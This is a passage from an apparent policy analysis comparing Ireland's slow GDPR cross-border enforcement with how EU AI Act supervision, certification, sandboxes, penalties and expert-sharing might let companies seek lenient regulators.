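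The 75 percent figure represents only six cases out of eight. ICCL found five Irish decisions in the EDPB's register and added three from January 2023. (It also says that the share would be 88 percent without the three additions, which is impossible with five decisions.) ICCL counts a case as "overruled" whenever the EDPB issued a binding decision, even if the EDPB agreed with Ireland on most points. Still, six disputes in eight cases is striking, because hardly any other authority had a dispute at all.

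ICCL also objected that many cases never reached a decision. The Irish authority's own statistics showed that 83 percent of the cross-border complaints it had concluded ended in what it calls amicable resolution, in which the complainant accepts a settlement. This can be the best result for someone who just wants a company to delete an old account, but it doesn't establish whether the company broke the law or help other users with the same problem. ICCL argued that using amicable resolution for repeat offenders went against the EDPB's guidelines.

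The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland issued its final decisions more than four and a half years later, in December 2022 and January 2023. Ireland had been willing to accept Meta's argument that its contract with users gave it a legal basis for targeted advertising, but the EDPB rejected that argument. Ireland then fined Meta €390 million over Facebook and Instagram, and fined WhatsApp €5.5 million.

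The EDPB also told Ireland to investigate further. Ireland challenged this in the General Court, arguing that the EDPB had no such power, and lost in January 2025. In a related case, a complainant had to sue the EDPB for access to the file behind the Facebook decision. The complainant won in July 2025, and the European Commission has appealed.

In its defence, the Irish authority points to the complexity of its cases, companies' right to be heard, and the size of its fines. Its fines are indeed large. In 2025 Ireland accounted for about 46 percent of the value of all fines reported by the EDPB's members. But some of the credit belongs to the authorities that objected to Ireland's proposed decisions. About €2.57 billion of the €4.04 billion in Irish fines comes from cases that the EDPB had to settle. These include the €1.2 billion fine on Meta, where Ireland had proposed an order to stop the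 transfers but no fine.

The remaining fines, about €1.47 billion, are better evidence in the Irish authority's favour. They include the fines on LinkedIn in 2024 and TikTok in 2025, which Ireland imposed without a binding decision from the EDPB. Other authorities have objected less to Ireland's draft decisions since 2023 than to its earlier ones.

### What caused the delays

A shortage of staff is the simplest explanation, and it must account for part of the problem. The Irish authority was about half its present size when it received cases against many of the world's largest companies. It would also explain why some inquiries sat for years while others moved quickly. However, ICCL did not think funding was the main cause, because by 2022 the authority's budget was about €23 million, close to the €24 million of its French counterpart.

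Between 2018 and 2022, some authorities much smaller than Ireland's issued more final decisions after cross-border investigations. ICCL counted 30 in Luxembourg, 19 in Estonia and 11 in Malta, compared with eight in Ireland. Most of the smaller authorities' cases were surely easier than an inquiry into Meta, so the comparison is not evidence that Ireland worked badly, but it does show that a small authority can get decisions through the one-stop shop when the cases are manageable.

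Irish procedure explains some of the time these cases took, though perhaps less than the authority's emphasis on due process suggests. In the WhatsApp case, the company's three formal rounds of comments took 120 of the 745 days before the draft decision. Another 230 days passed between the start of the decision-making stage and the first preliminary findings. Using a separate investigator and decision-maker probably added work, because the second person had to learn the file and reached different conclusions on some points. But Irish law does not force the authority to take six years, since it finished the inquiry into copied Facebook data in 19 months.

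Critics also suspect that Ireland is lenient with companies it depends on. The suspicion is reasonable because ten corporate groups, most of them foreign, pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. The low fines in Ireland's early drafts fit this explanation too.

The authority's slowest cases fit the economic dependence theory less well. Its inquiry into the University of Limerick has a file number from July 2019 and ended in December 2025 with a fine of €98,000. An inquiry into a Dublin education board took almost as long. The Irish economy depends on neither body. Luxembourg also fits the theory poorly, since Amazon is one of its largest private employers and still received a record fine. Economic dependence may influence how well a government funds its authority, but the case records discussed here contain no sign of ministers interfering in a decision.

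The one-stop shop made Ireland's delays a problem for the whole EU, though it did not cause them. People in Portugal hardly notice if Germany's authorities fall behind on a case against a German shop, but everyone had to wait when Ireland fell behind on Google. France's large authority does not have to wait in cookie cases, because the cookie rules belong to a separate law without a one-stop shop. It imposed fines of €487 million in 2025, mostly on Google and Shein for breaking those rules.

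The most likely explanation is therefore a backlog that formed in the early years, with some inquiries left unfinished while others took priority, under a system in which nobody else could step in. Staff shortages and careful procedure fed the backlog. Adding staff later helped with new work but did not rescue the oldest files. (Cases that finish last are bound to be the slow ones, so the long inquiries that ended in 2026 do not prove that the authority is getting slower.)

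### Did companies choose Ireland for its regulator?

Most of the big companies were in Ireland long before the one-stop shop existed, so they cannot have come because of it. Apple opened its factory in Cork in 1980, and Microsoft came in 1985. Google chose Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003, and Facebook did the same in 2008, ten years before the GDPR took effect. Amazon had likewise been running its European business from Luxembourg since the 2000s.

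The evidence for tax is much better. Ireland has had a corporate tax rate of 12.5 percent since 2003, although the largest groups now pay at least 15 percent. The European Commission spent years in court over Apple's tax treatment in Ireland and Amazon's in Luxembourg. It lost the Amazon case in 2023 and won the Apple case in 2024. Ireland also offers an English-speaking workforce and easy recruitment from the rest of the EU. Once several technology companies had settled in Dublin, others could hire experienced staff there.

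A company can move responsibility for personal data without moving its head office, as Google did in January 2019, so dates of arrival alone do not explain how these cases came to Ireland and Luxembourg. TikTok's move looks more suspicious because the Dutch authority was already investigating it in 2020 when it made its Irish company responsible for European users' data. The Dutch authority could then fine TikTok only for a breach that had already ended, and had to pass the rest of the case to Ireland. It fined TikTok €750,000 in 2021.

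The timing suited TikTok but does not establish its motive, because TikTok was also building up a large workforce in Dublin and needed an EU base after Brexit. If it hoped for leniency, it did not get it, as Ireland has since fined it €875 million in two cases. Internal documents comparing regulators would be much stronger evidence that a company chose a country for its regulator. So would a decision to move responsibility for its data to a country where it had almost no staff.

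A company might also value a regulator for reasons other than leniency. An authority that works in English and already knows how advertising technology operates is easier to deal with, even if it is strict. The Irish authority argued in its funding request that its reputation helps the country to host such companies. This suggests that supervision is part of what Ireland offers investors, but not that investors expect it to be weak.

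### The one-stop shop since 2023

Most cross-border cases never become public disputes. In 2025 the authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases, started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures and issued 572 final decisions. The EDPB issued no binding decision for the second year running. It credits better cooperation and consensus among the authorities, which is plausible, since the Irish authority now knows from earlier disputes what the others expect. But the lack of disputes is not evidence about cases still waiting for a draft decision.

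Ireland's Data Protection Commission has also become more productive, concluding 208 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2025, up 43 percent, according to Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. The regulator reported 163 amicable resolutions through the one-stop shop that year, compared with 115 in 2024. If those 163 are among the 208, nearly four in five complaints were still resolved amicably.

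An EU regulation on GDPR procedure, published in December 2025, will introduce the missing deadline for investigations when it applies from 2 April 2027. Heise's *EU Member States Approve Faster Cross-Border Data Protection Procedures* describes it as aimed mainly at the "Ireland problem". Authorities will have 15 months to complete an investigation, with up to 12 more in particularly complex cases, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. They will have 12 months for simple cases, and will be able to close a complaint early if the company has already fixed the problem, unless the complainant objects.

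The WhatsApp inquiry took a little over 24 months to produce a draft, so it would have needed most of the extension. The Google inquiry took 79 months, almost three times the new maximum of 27. A firm date should make it harder to leave a file untouched for years, and it lets other authorities complain about a missed deadline. But *Cross-border processing complaints* (Mac Ardle, 2025) points out that an authority that misses the deadline can still issue a valid decision. This protects people from losing a good case through official delay, but it also limits the deadline's force against an authority that cannot or will not meet it.

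The new time limits apply only to cases opened after they take effect, according to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*. They therefore don't cover the Data Protection Commission's inquiry into X, formerly Twitter, which opened in February 2026 and has no deadline. The inquiry concerns sexualised images of real people, including children, apparently made with X's AI model Grok.

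## Whether companies can choose their supervisor under the AI Act

Ireland's delays under the GDPR raise the question of whether a weak AI authority could hold up enforcement for the whole EU in the same way. Companies might then seek out the weakest one, which critics call forum-shopping. Shadow AI Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement member states behind schedule* (2026), a post on an anonymous website, warns that providers may "gravitate toward those jurisdictions for initial market entry". Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

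1. A company can choose which national authority supervises it.
2. Some authorities are more lenient than others, or have too few staff to act.
3. If the chosen authority does nothing, the company is safe in the rest of the EU as well.
4. That safety is worth more to the company than the cost of arranging it.
5. Companies will therefore gather under the weakest authorities, and governments that want to attract them will have a reason to keep supervision weak.

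Authorities differ in staff and money, and they will probably differ in how they read the law too. The law firm CMS, in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, points out that each of them could interpret the Act in its own way. Its count is far above the 41 in the ADAPT mapping, probably because CMS includes every existing product safety authority. Classifying AI by risk leaves authorities much room to disagree. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites a 2023 study by the German initiative appliedAI in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI. The study predates the final law, but one authority could still consider a company's product high-risk while another does not.

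The other premises are much weaker, at least for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools.

### Any authority can act where a system is sold

The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's one-stop shop, as Marcelin also notes. Under Article 79, any market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk must evaluate it, wherever the provider has its head office. A company in Valletta that sells a hiring tool to German employers therefore answers to the German authority as well as the Maltese one. The German authority can demand the company's documents in a language its officials easily understand, order corrections and ban the tool from the German market. The main exception is for systems that the AI Office supervises, because no national authority is in charge of their providers.

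The provider's home authority has a few extra jobs, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act. For example, its state decides how a provider's documents stay available after a bankruptcy. Its inspectors can also visit the company's offices, while a foreign authority would need help to do so. These jobs and this practical advantage don't give the home authority a right to keep other authorities out.

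The Act is less clear about which authority supervises deployers. If a retailer runs its recruitment for ten countries from an office in Dublin, the Irish authority can plausibly claim a case about it, and so can the Polish one if the rejected applicants live in Poland. A company might gain something by centralising such work under a supervisor it likes, at least until a court settles the point. Most deployers can't do this because their work is tied to a place, as it is for a supermarket chain with shops in Latvia.

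### How a national ban spreads

If the German authority finds that the tool breaks the Act and that the problem extends beyond Germany, it must tell the Commission and the other states what it found and what it has ordered the company to do. The company must then correct every copy it has sold in the EU. If it does, the case ends, and employers in the other countries get the corrected version without any action by their own authorities.

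If the company does not make adequate corrections in time, the German authority bans the tool in Germany and sends a second notification, after which other authorities and the Commission have a limited time to object. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified, and every authority must promptly take suitable measures on its own market, such as withdrawing the tool.

If someone objects, the Commission consults the German authority and the company, then decides whether the ban is justified. If it is, all member states must restrict the tool. If not, Germany must lift its ban. The limits in the table come from Articles 79 and 81.

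| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Other states or the Commission object | 3 months from the notification of the ban | 30 days |
| The Commission decides, if there is an objection | 6 months from the same notification | 60 days |
| Other states act | Without undue delay | Without undue delay |

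The Commission's six months run from the notification, so an authority that objects on the last permitted day leaves the Commission only about three months to decide. The Act sets no consequence for a late decision.

Say the German authority reaches its finding on 1 March 2029 and gives the company until 22 March. It bans the tool and notifies the other states on 10 April. Malta has until 10 July to object, and the Commission has until 10 October to decide. The procedure takes a little over seven months after the evaluation, which has no deadline.

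A lenient authority can thus delay the spread of a ban but cannot veto it. It also cannot clear a product for the rest of the EU. If Malta examines the tool and finds nothing wrong, Germany may still examine it and reach the opposite conclusion. Article 46 lets an authority allow a high-risk system into use before its conformity check is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security, but this permission covers only that state's territory, and other states have 15 days to object.

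Some national measures are harder to extend to other member states. Article 83, which covers formal faults such as missing technical documentation, has no procedure for extending a national ban. Under Article 82, the Commission reviews national measures on systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk, and it has no deadline for its decision.

### A hiring tool sold in ten countries

A hypothetical example with invented figures illustrates the incentives. A company in Malta sells its hiring tool in ten member states and earns €10 million a year: €3.5 million in Germany, €2 million in France, €4.4 million across seven other countries, and €100,000 in Malta. It saves €400,000 a year by neglecting data quality and bias testing, and the Maltese authority never acts against it.

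The company's risk comes from the other nine authorities. If one of them gets the tool taken off the EU market until the company rebuilds it, the company loses half a year's sales (€5 million). The table assumes that each authority is equally likely to act in a given year and decides independently of the others.

| Chance that each authority acts | Chance that at least one of the nine acts | Expected loss a year |
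|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.4% | €220,000 |
| 1% | 8.6% | €430,000 |
| 5% | 37% | €1.8 million |
| 10% | 61% | €3.1 million |

Even at 1 percent, a low level of supervision, the expected loss slightly exceeds the €400,000 saved. If the Maltese authority also had a 1 percent chance of acting, the total risk would rise only from 8.6 to 9.6 percent. A home authority that never acts is therefore worth about €46,000 a year to this company, which would barely cover the cost of moving an office. Under a one-stop shop led by Malta, the same inactivity would remove the entire risk.

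Access to the whole market arguably removes the incentive to shop around for a supervisor, because a company that wants to sell in Germany and France has to satisfy their authorities or hope that they don't look. The threat to its sales also matters far more than the fine. A small company with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for breaching a provider's duties, which is less than it saves in one year.

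Weak supervision across the EU gives companies a reason to cut corners but very little reason to move to Malta, so it lends little support to predictions of a race to the laxest state. The other nine authorities may be almost as passive as Malta's. If each has a 0.5 percent chance of acting, neglecting the tests is profitable, but it is also profitable for a company in Munich. A better argument for expecting such a race is that authorities do not decide independently. If all nine assume that the home authority is handling the matter, the chance that any of them acts could be close to zero, and the home authority's leniency would matter a great deal.

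Shadow AI Watch's worry about where companies first enter the market is also partly justified, because of the exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start. One lawful sale in Malta in November 2027 could secure the exemption for identical copies sold later in Germany. But stand-alone systems need no official approval before launch in any state, so an equally early sale in Berlin or anywhere else in the EU would have the same effect.

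### Representatives and head offices

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in any one of the member states before selling a high-risk system in the EU. The representative keeps the technical documentation available for ten years, answers authorities' requests and cooperates with them, and authorities may deal with it instead of the provider. A Californian company might choose Ireland or Malta because officials and lawyers there work in English.

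Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, the state where a non-EU company bases its representative generally supervises the company. The AI Act has no such rule. A French authority can send a request for documents to a representative in Malta, who must supply them or face a fine. The representative must also give up its mandate, and tell the authorities why, if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. A representative that depends on one large client will be reluctant to do that, whichever country it works in.

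There is no evidence yet of how companies will use this choice, since the duty for stand-alone systems starts in December 2027. It should be fairly easy to study after that, because providers have to enter their representative's address in the EU database, most of which is public. If a hundred American providers all had representatives in one very small state, that would at least call for an explanation.

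Moving the head office is an even weaker way to avoid supervision. It costs more, and the company is still subject to the authorities in every country where it sells. A company that is important to a small country's economy may get gentler treatment there, but the big technology companies in Dublin mostly came for other reasons, which will also influence where AI companies settle.

### Choosing a certifier

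Companies have more freedom to choose a notified body, but most providers of stand-alone systems don't need one. Under Article 43, a provider of a biometric system needs an outside check if harmonised standards don't exist or it hasn't fully applied them. Gardhouse and colleagues reported that the standards for high-risk systems were expected in the last quarter of 2026. For AI in regulated products, the product law determines whether the manufacturer needs a notified body.

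A provider that needs a certificate from a notified body may generally go to any such body in the EU. (For biometric systems meant for the police or for immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority does the check itself.) A German manufacturer can use a Slovenian certifier if it is quicker or cheaper, and the certificate is valid in Germany. The certifier earns a fee, and its country may gain some skilled jobs. A lenient decision in one state can therefore have effects across the EU. The forum-shopping argument thus fits certification better than it fits supervision of hiring tools.

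Medical devices are the closest precedent, because manufacturers have long been able to choose among competing certifiers in different countries. In 2012 reporters for the medical journal BMJ and The Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with serious design faults and found certifiers in central Europe willing to approve it.

The best-known failure, however, involved a certifier from the EU's most populous state. In 2010 French inspectors discovered that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection group, had audited the company's quality system for years without noticing. Poly Implant Prothèse had deceived the auditors, so this was not simply a case of leniency, but it suggests that avoiding certifiers from small countries would be a poor way to avoid bad certificates.

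The EU responded by sending experts from the Commission and other states to assess device certifiers together with the national authority. Some certifiers gave up the work or lost their approval. The stricter system then had too little capacity, and in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers several more years to get new certificates. A certifier with a long queue has little need to attract customers by being lenient. AI certification may begin with a similar shortage, which would limit shopping for a lenient certifier while it lasts but would also delay honest companies.

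The AI Act does not itself require joint assessments of this kind, though they may apply where a certifier seeks approval under device law and the AI Act together. The AI Act's own safeguards are lighter. Other states and the Commission have two weeks to object to a new notified body that has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it has none. The Commission can investigate a notified body whose competence is in doubt and, if the national authority fails to act, suspend or withdraw its approval. Notified bodies must also tell each other when they refuse or withdraw a certificate, so a certifier in Slovenia should know if a company has already failed in Germany.

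A small state can add its own check when approving certifiers. Under the Government of Malta's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations, 2025* (2025), the national accreditation board assesses applicants, and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority then decides whether to approve them. This makes it harder for one office to approve a certifier for business reasons.

The provider's home authority has real influence if a notified body loses its approval altogether. Certificates that the body issued properly can remain valid for nine months if the home authority confirms that the systems present no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The home authority may then extend them three months at a time, up to 12 months in total. A lenient authority could therefore help a local manufacturer keep selling across the EU, but only if another notified body agreed to take on the product,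 and authorities in other states could still ban it.

### Choosing a sandbox

Companies that have not yet launched a product may also choose among regulatory sandboxes, which are normally free for small companies. The amended Act requires sandboxes to be open to any provider that meets the selection criteria. Malta's regulations give priority to small companies with a registered office or branch anywhere in the EU, so a French start-up could apply without opening an office in Malta.

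A participating company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined for breaches of the AI Act during the experiment, but it remains liable for any damage it causes. Afterwards it receives an exit report on what it did and the results. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account" to speed up conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The Commission's detailed rules must also ensure that taking part has the same legal effects throughout the EU.

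A favourable report from an undemanding sandbox could therefore help a company in Germany. If a notified body has to check the product, the report may shorten the check. A hiring tool needs no such check, so the report would mainly help in a later investigation, when the company could show that another authority had looked at its tests and raised no serious concern. A German official with too many cases might well investigate no further.

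But the report does not certify that the system complies, and it covers the version the company tested. If the company retrained the model after leaving the sandbox, the German authority could reasonably give the report little weight. The authority can also run the paired-CV test itself.

Secrecy is a bigger weakness. The Commission and the AI Board may read an exit report only if the provider agrees, and it can be published only if both the provider and the national authority agree. Companies can therefore advertise good reports and withhold critical ones. Authorities must publish annual reports on their sandboxes, which would be more useful if they included how many companies applied from abroad, how many were admitted, and how many left with unresolved problems. Without these figures, it will be hard to tell whether supervision in a popular sandbox is effective or just lenient.

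### Different penalties

States write their own penalty rules within the Act's maximum fines, but those rules cannot yet be fully compared. In April 2026, Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, found that of the 19 countries it had surveyed, only Denmark, Finland and Italy had a national AI law in place, while nine others had proposals.

National rules can depart considerably from the Act, as Malta's already do. Malta's regulations set a maximum penalty for any breach of €350,000 or 1 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The table compares that maximum with the Act's limits for three hypothetical companies, the smallest of which counts as a small company under EU rules.

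| Worldwide turnover | Act: breach of a provider's duties | Act: prohibited practice | Malta's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million | €120,000 | €280,000 | €350,000 |
| €1 billion | €30 million | €70 million | €10 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €1.4 billion | €200 million |

For a large provider, Malta's maximum fine is a third of the Act's for breaching its duties and a seventh for engaging in a prohibited practice. For the smallest companies, it is higher than the Act allows, but the Act ought to prevail because EU regulations override conflicting national law. The Maltese rule also applies "without prejudice" to the Act's provisions on penalties, which suggests that the higher fines for large companies remain available. A company facing a €30 million fine on that basis would certainly challenge the Maltese authority's power to impose it, and the courts would have to decide.

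The Maltese authority can also charge up to €12,000 for each day that a breach continues, which is a serious threat to a small company, or it can settle for a warning or a written promise to stop. It has to start proceedings within two years of the alleged breach. The AI Office has five years for the systems it supervises, counted from the day the breach ends if it is a continuing one. The Maltese regulations have no such rule for continuing breaches, so a company that launched a tool in January 2028 might argue that by February 2030 it was too late to start proceedings.

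A company gains from these rules only if Malta is the state that fines it. The German authority applies German penalty rules to breaches in Germany, even if the company is Maltese. Several states may fine the same company, although each must consider any fines the others have already imposed for the same breach.

A small fine at home might protect a company elsewhere, because EU law forbids punishing someone twice for the same offence. In 2023, in a case about Volkswagen's diesel software, the Court of Justice held that this can rule out a fine in one state once a penalty in another for identical facts has become final. A company could therefore accept a modest Maltese fine quickly and use it to resist a much larger German one. It would have to persuade a court that selling the tool in Malta and in Germany were the same facts, which is far from certain. The rule also would not stop Germany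 from banning the tool. Still, authorities with a case in common would be wise to talk before any of them closes it with a fine.

### When every authority can act and none does

Without a lead authority, one weak office cannot block a case, but no authority has to act first either. If rejected applicants complain about the Maltese tool in ten countries, each authority can reasonably hope that another will do the work. The one that investigates pays for the engineer and the court case, while people in all ten countries benefit.

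The duty to evaluate risky systems does not solve this, because each authority decides when a few complaints give it sufficient reason to start. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that authorities must inform each other of the measures they adopt and the results of their risk evaluations. The Act does not require them to tell each other about complaints they have set aside, so Spain could assume for a year that Germany was investigating a system when no authority was.

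Under the GDPR, people at least knew which authority to blame for inaction. Critics could count Ireland's unfinished cases, and the European Data Protection Board could tell Ireland to investigate further. Under the AI Act, if ten authorities could act and none does, each can truthfully say that the others could have acted.

Some authority will probably investigate the ten-country tool eventually, because it is sold in Germany. In the earlier example of two authorities, a 150-day case took about 1 percent of the larger authority's investigation time and 21 percent of the smaller one's. Germany could therefore investigate with a much smaller share of its time than Latvia, and it has more people to protect because it accounts for more than a third of the tool's sales. Latvia, with 2 percent of the sales, would use a fifth of its investigation time mostly for the benefit of people elsewhere.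 It makes sense for Latvia to wait for Germany and then enforce the result, provided that Germany does start an investigation.

A tool sold only in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania has no obvious investigator. Each of the three authorities would find the case expensive, and no country has a much larger share of the users than the others. The authorities would have to agree on which of them should take the case.

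The worst gap is in the supervision of systems used in a single small state. Suppose a company sells a tool that sorts applications for social housing and works only in Latvian. No other state's authority has any users to protect. Providers report serious incidents to the authority of the state where the incidents happened, so the other authorities do not receive those reports. The Commission learns of serious incidents, but the AI Office cannot take over supervision of the tool if it runs on another company's model and is not part of a large platform.

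Large countries can also leave such gaps. Austria had not appointed a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu (2026). But German authorities are likely to come across many of the German-language products used in Austria, because companies also sell them in Germany. Nobody outside Latvia is likely to come across the housing tool. If the Latvian authority's only engineer has resigned, the company can neglect its tests without moving to another country.

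## Sharing experts, tests and investigations between states

A Latvian authority whose only engineer has resigned can seek five kinds of help from elsewhere in the EU under the AI Act and Regulation 2019/1020, the general law on market surveillance.

| Help | Who can ask | Who pays | Time limit | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from the scientific panel | Market surveillance authorities | The state may owe a fee | Two weeks to decide on the request; none for the work | Panel appointed in June |
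| EU testing support | Market surveillance authorities, the AI Board, the Commission | The EU can fund it | None | Unclear whether any facility exists |
| Joint investigations | Market surveillance authorities and the Commission can propose them | Presumably each participant | None | Available in law |
| Mutual assistance | Market surveillance authorities | No fee in the law | 30 days for information | Available in law |
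| Information on an underlying model | Market surveillance authorities with a stalled high-risk case | No fee in the law | 30 days | Available in law |

Most of this help is for investigating high-risk systems, and the requirements for those systems do not start until December 2027, so a lack of cases in 2026 would prove little. For now, it is more useful to look at what the Commission and the states have set up.

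### The scientific panel

The scientific panel is the furthest along. The Commission opened applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's published list includes at least one national of each of the twelve smaller states. Their nationals hold 14 of the 60 seats, or 23 percent, although these states have only about 8 percent of the EU's population. But members serve in a personal capacity, so Malta, for example, has no special claim on the Maltese member's time.

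The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how an authority can borrow experts from the panel. The authority sends the AI Office a request that explains why it needs the help and why the request is proportionate. The AI Office considers how much capacity the panel has and whether other states will still get access to it. It has two weeks to decide, starting when it considers the request complete. If it agrees, the Commission appoints two contributors and a rapporteur to lead the task.

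Each task takes three experts, so the panel's 60 members could handle 20 tasks at once if they did nothing else. But most of them have academic jobs, and they serve 27 member states as well as the AI Office, whose needs look quite different from those of a national authority testing a hiring tool. The Commission describes the members' expertise mainly in terms of general-purpose models, including capability evaluation, cyber offence and the measurement of computing power. On 9 October 2026 it convened a special meeting of the panel on loss of control over models, how well people can monitor them, and AI that improves itself. Some members surely know how to test for age bias, but that does not seem to be the main reason they were chosen.

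The panel members' two-year terms end around June 2028, six months after the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start. The Commission can renew the terms, but an expert who joined the Riga investigation that spring might leave the panel before the authority reached a finding.

The cost is also hard to predict. The Commission pays experts for tasks the AI Office requests, but a state that asks for help may have to pay them itself, at the Commission's rate. Neither Article 69 of the AI Act nor the panel's rules give an amount. Using invented figures, three experts working 20 days each at €500 a day would cost €30,000. That is far cheaper than employing three specialists, but it is about 4 percent of what Malta's data protection commissioner had available to spend in 2023.

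The Commission's page on the panel, updated in November 2026, lists support for market surveillance among the panel's responsibilities but gives no example. The panel still looks like the best option for the Latvian housing tool, because a request can involve just one country. But the panel has one Latvian member, so the other two experts on the task would probably need translations.

### Tests, joint investigations and mutual assistance

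Even with expert advice, the authority would still lack a laboratory. Under Article 84 of the AI Act, the Commission must designate one or more EU testing support structures, which test AI systems for national authorities, develop test methods and give technical advice. Article 69, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to coordinate this testing support with the panel's work and help states reach the experts in time.

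A shared testing facility could be the most valuable help for a very small state. An official in Riga could arrange access to a hiring tool, and the facility could send back the tool's scores for several thousand matched pairs of CVs. It could then reuse the test for the next country that asked. But it is unclear whether the Commission had designated a facility by late 2026, and a new one would need staff, secure computers and rules for handling companies' data before December 2027.

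Joint investigations depend less on new institutions. Under Article 74(11) (artificialintelligenceact.eu), national authorities and the Commission can propose them for categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in two or more member states. The AI Office helps coordinate them. A hiring tool sold in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could qualify. The Latvian housing tool is used only in Latvia, so it could not qualify however badly it worked.

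A joint investigation could also help when ten authorities are each waiting for another to act. One could examine the documents while another ran the tests, and only one would have to issue the order, since a justified ban extends to the other states' markets. Regulation 2019/1020 lets each participant use the results in its own investigations. But joint investigations have no common budget, and an authority that proposes one cannot oblige others to join.

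An authority can request mutual assistance when it cannot get information because the information is in another country. For example, if the German authority has tried and failed to get a Maltese company's test records, it can send a reasoned request to the Maltese authority, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The Maltese authority may refuse if the request lacks a proper justification or if answering it would substantially impair its own work. The second reason could often be true for an office with about five AI specialists.

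The procedure gives an authority information but does not lend it engineers. The German authority remains responsible for its case unless the Maltese one agrees to take it over. Under the same rule, Latvia could pass a difficult case to a larger authority willing to accept it. Germany might well agree if German employers used the same product, but it would have little reason to take a case about a tool that works only in Latvian.

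### Questions about the underlying model

When the missing information concerns a general-purpose model, the national authority can turn to the AI Office, which also has 30 days to reply. The Act's preamble, reproduced by Springlex, applies the mutual assistance procedure to these requests. This could help a small authority a lot, because an American developer is more likely to take a question seriously from the body that supervises its models. But 30 days is short if the AI Office has to get the answer from the developer.

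The preamble also covers general-purpose systems that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chatbot an employer uses to rank job applicants. National authorities should evaluate such a system together with the AI Office and inform the other states. If the same company built both the chatbot and its model, the AI Office normally supervises the chatbot alone, and the national authority can only ask the Office to act.

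### The GDPR's pool of experts

Data protection authorities have had a similar service since 2022, the European Data Protection Board's Support Pool of Experts, which keeps a list of outside specialists. When an authority or the Board proposes a project, the Board describes the work and contacts the most qualified person on the list first.

By the end of 2025 the pool had launched 30 projects and completed 25, according to the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026). Only nine authorities had proposed projects since the start, although the Board brings together authorities from 30 countries.

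The pool's list had 635 names by then, but the EDPB's *Support Pool of Experts (SPE) Programme* reports that just 20 experts had worked on the first 22 projects. Only 181 of the 635 had confirmed technical expertise, and the rest were legal experts.

The table shows four projects that began with the needs of a particular national authority. The dates for the first two come from the EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2024* (2025).

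| Authority | Subject | Start and finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (federal) | Measuring bias in AI; correcting and deleting data in AI systems | November 2023 to March 2024 | 4 months |
| Netherlands | Enforcing a fine outside the EU | November 2023 to April 2024 | 5 months |
| Croatia | Privacy risks of large language models | September 2024 to April 2025 | 7 months |
| Belgium | The market in personal data | November 2024 to September 2025 | 10 months |

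Authorities have rarely used the pool for individual cases. The EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts* (2024), which covers the programme's first two years, mentions one authority that got an expert's help with an enforcement action, but the details are confidential. The Dutch project also concerned a specific case, where the authority wanted to know what it could do under US law to collect a fine. Most other projects produced things that any authority could use, such as training courses, summaries of past decisions and software.

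The European Data Protection Board's website auditing tool is probably the best argument for sharing. Earlier tools were either very limited or required advanced technical skills. The Board hired one expert to build a program that records which trackers a website uses, sorts the evidence and generates a report. An official still decides whether the site breaks the law. A later version lets colleagues share their work through a secure database. Malta's data protection commissioner, with 15 staff, could hardly have developed this alone, but anyone can now use it for free.

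Croatia, the only smaller state in the table, has used the pool at least twice. It got the report on language models and a training programme for data protection officers in health and education. Its authority had been receiving more and more questions from organisations that wanted to use language models, and it can answer many of them at once by publishing a guide.

AI supervisors could copy this approach by commissioning a shared version of the paired-CV test. They could start from the German project, because one of its two reports covers methods and tools for measuring bias. According to the EDPB, the report concludes that such tools need to be combined with knowledge of the social context. In the Riga case, this would require someone who knows which schools and qualifications on a Latvian CV date from before 1991 and so reveal the applicant's age. An outside expert could write the software,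 but the authority would have to supply that knowledge.

Working at the pace of these projects would be acceptable for an ordinary evaluation, which has no deadline, but too slow after a serious incident, when the authority has seven days to act.

The Board also trains authorities' own staff. About 50 specialists from 27 authorities attended a two-day course on auditing mobile apps in Brussels in September 2024, and for at least 20 of them it was their first Board event in Brussels. The 2025 course was on AI and how to audit it. This training helps Malta and Denmark with both data protection and AI supervision, because their data protection authorities also supervise AI under the AI Act. Lithuania's telecoms regulator can use the published reports and software, but the courses and the pool are for data protection authorities.

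Authorities can share inspection plans as well as experts. According to the EDPB's annual report, 32 data protection authorities carried out a joint examination in 2025 of how organisations handle requests to delete personal data. They received responses from 764 organisations, or about 24 per authority. AI authorities could use the same method to check hiring tools that providers have registered as not high-risk. A small authority would need to examine only a couple of dozen files, using jointly written questions. The results could show which companies to investigate first, though they would not replace a full investigation.

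### Cooperation among AI authorities so far

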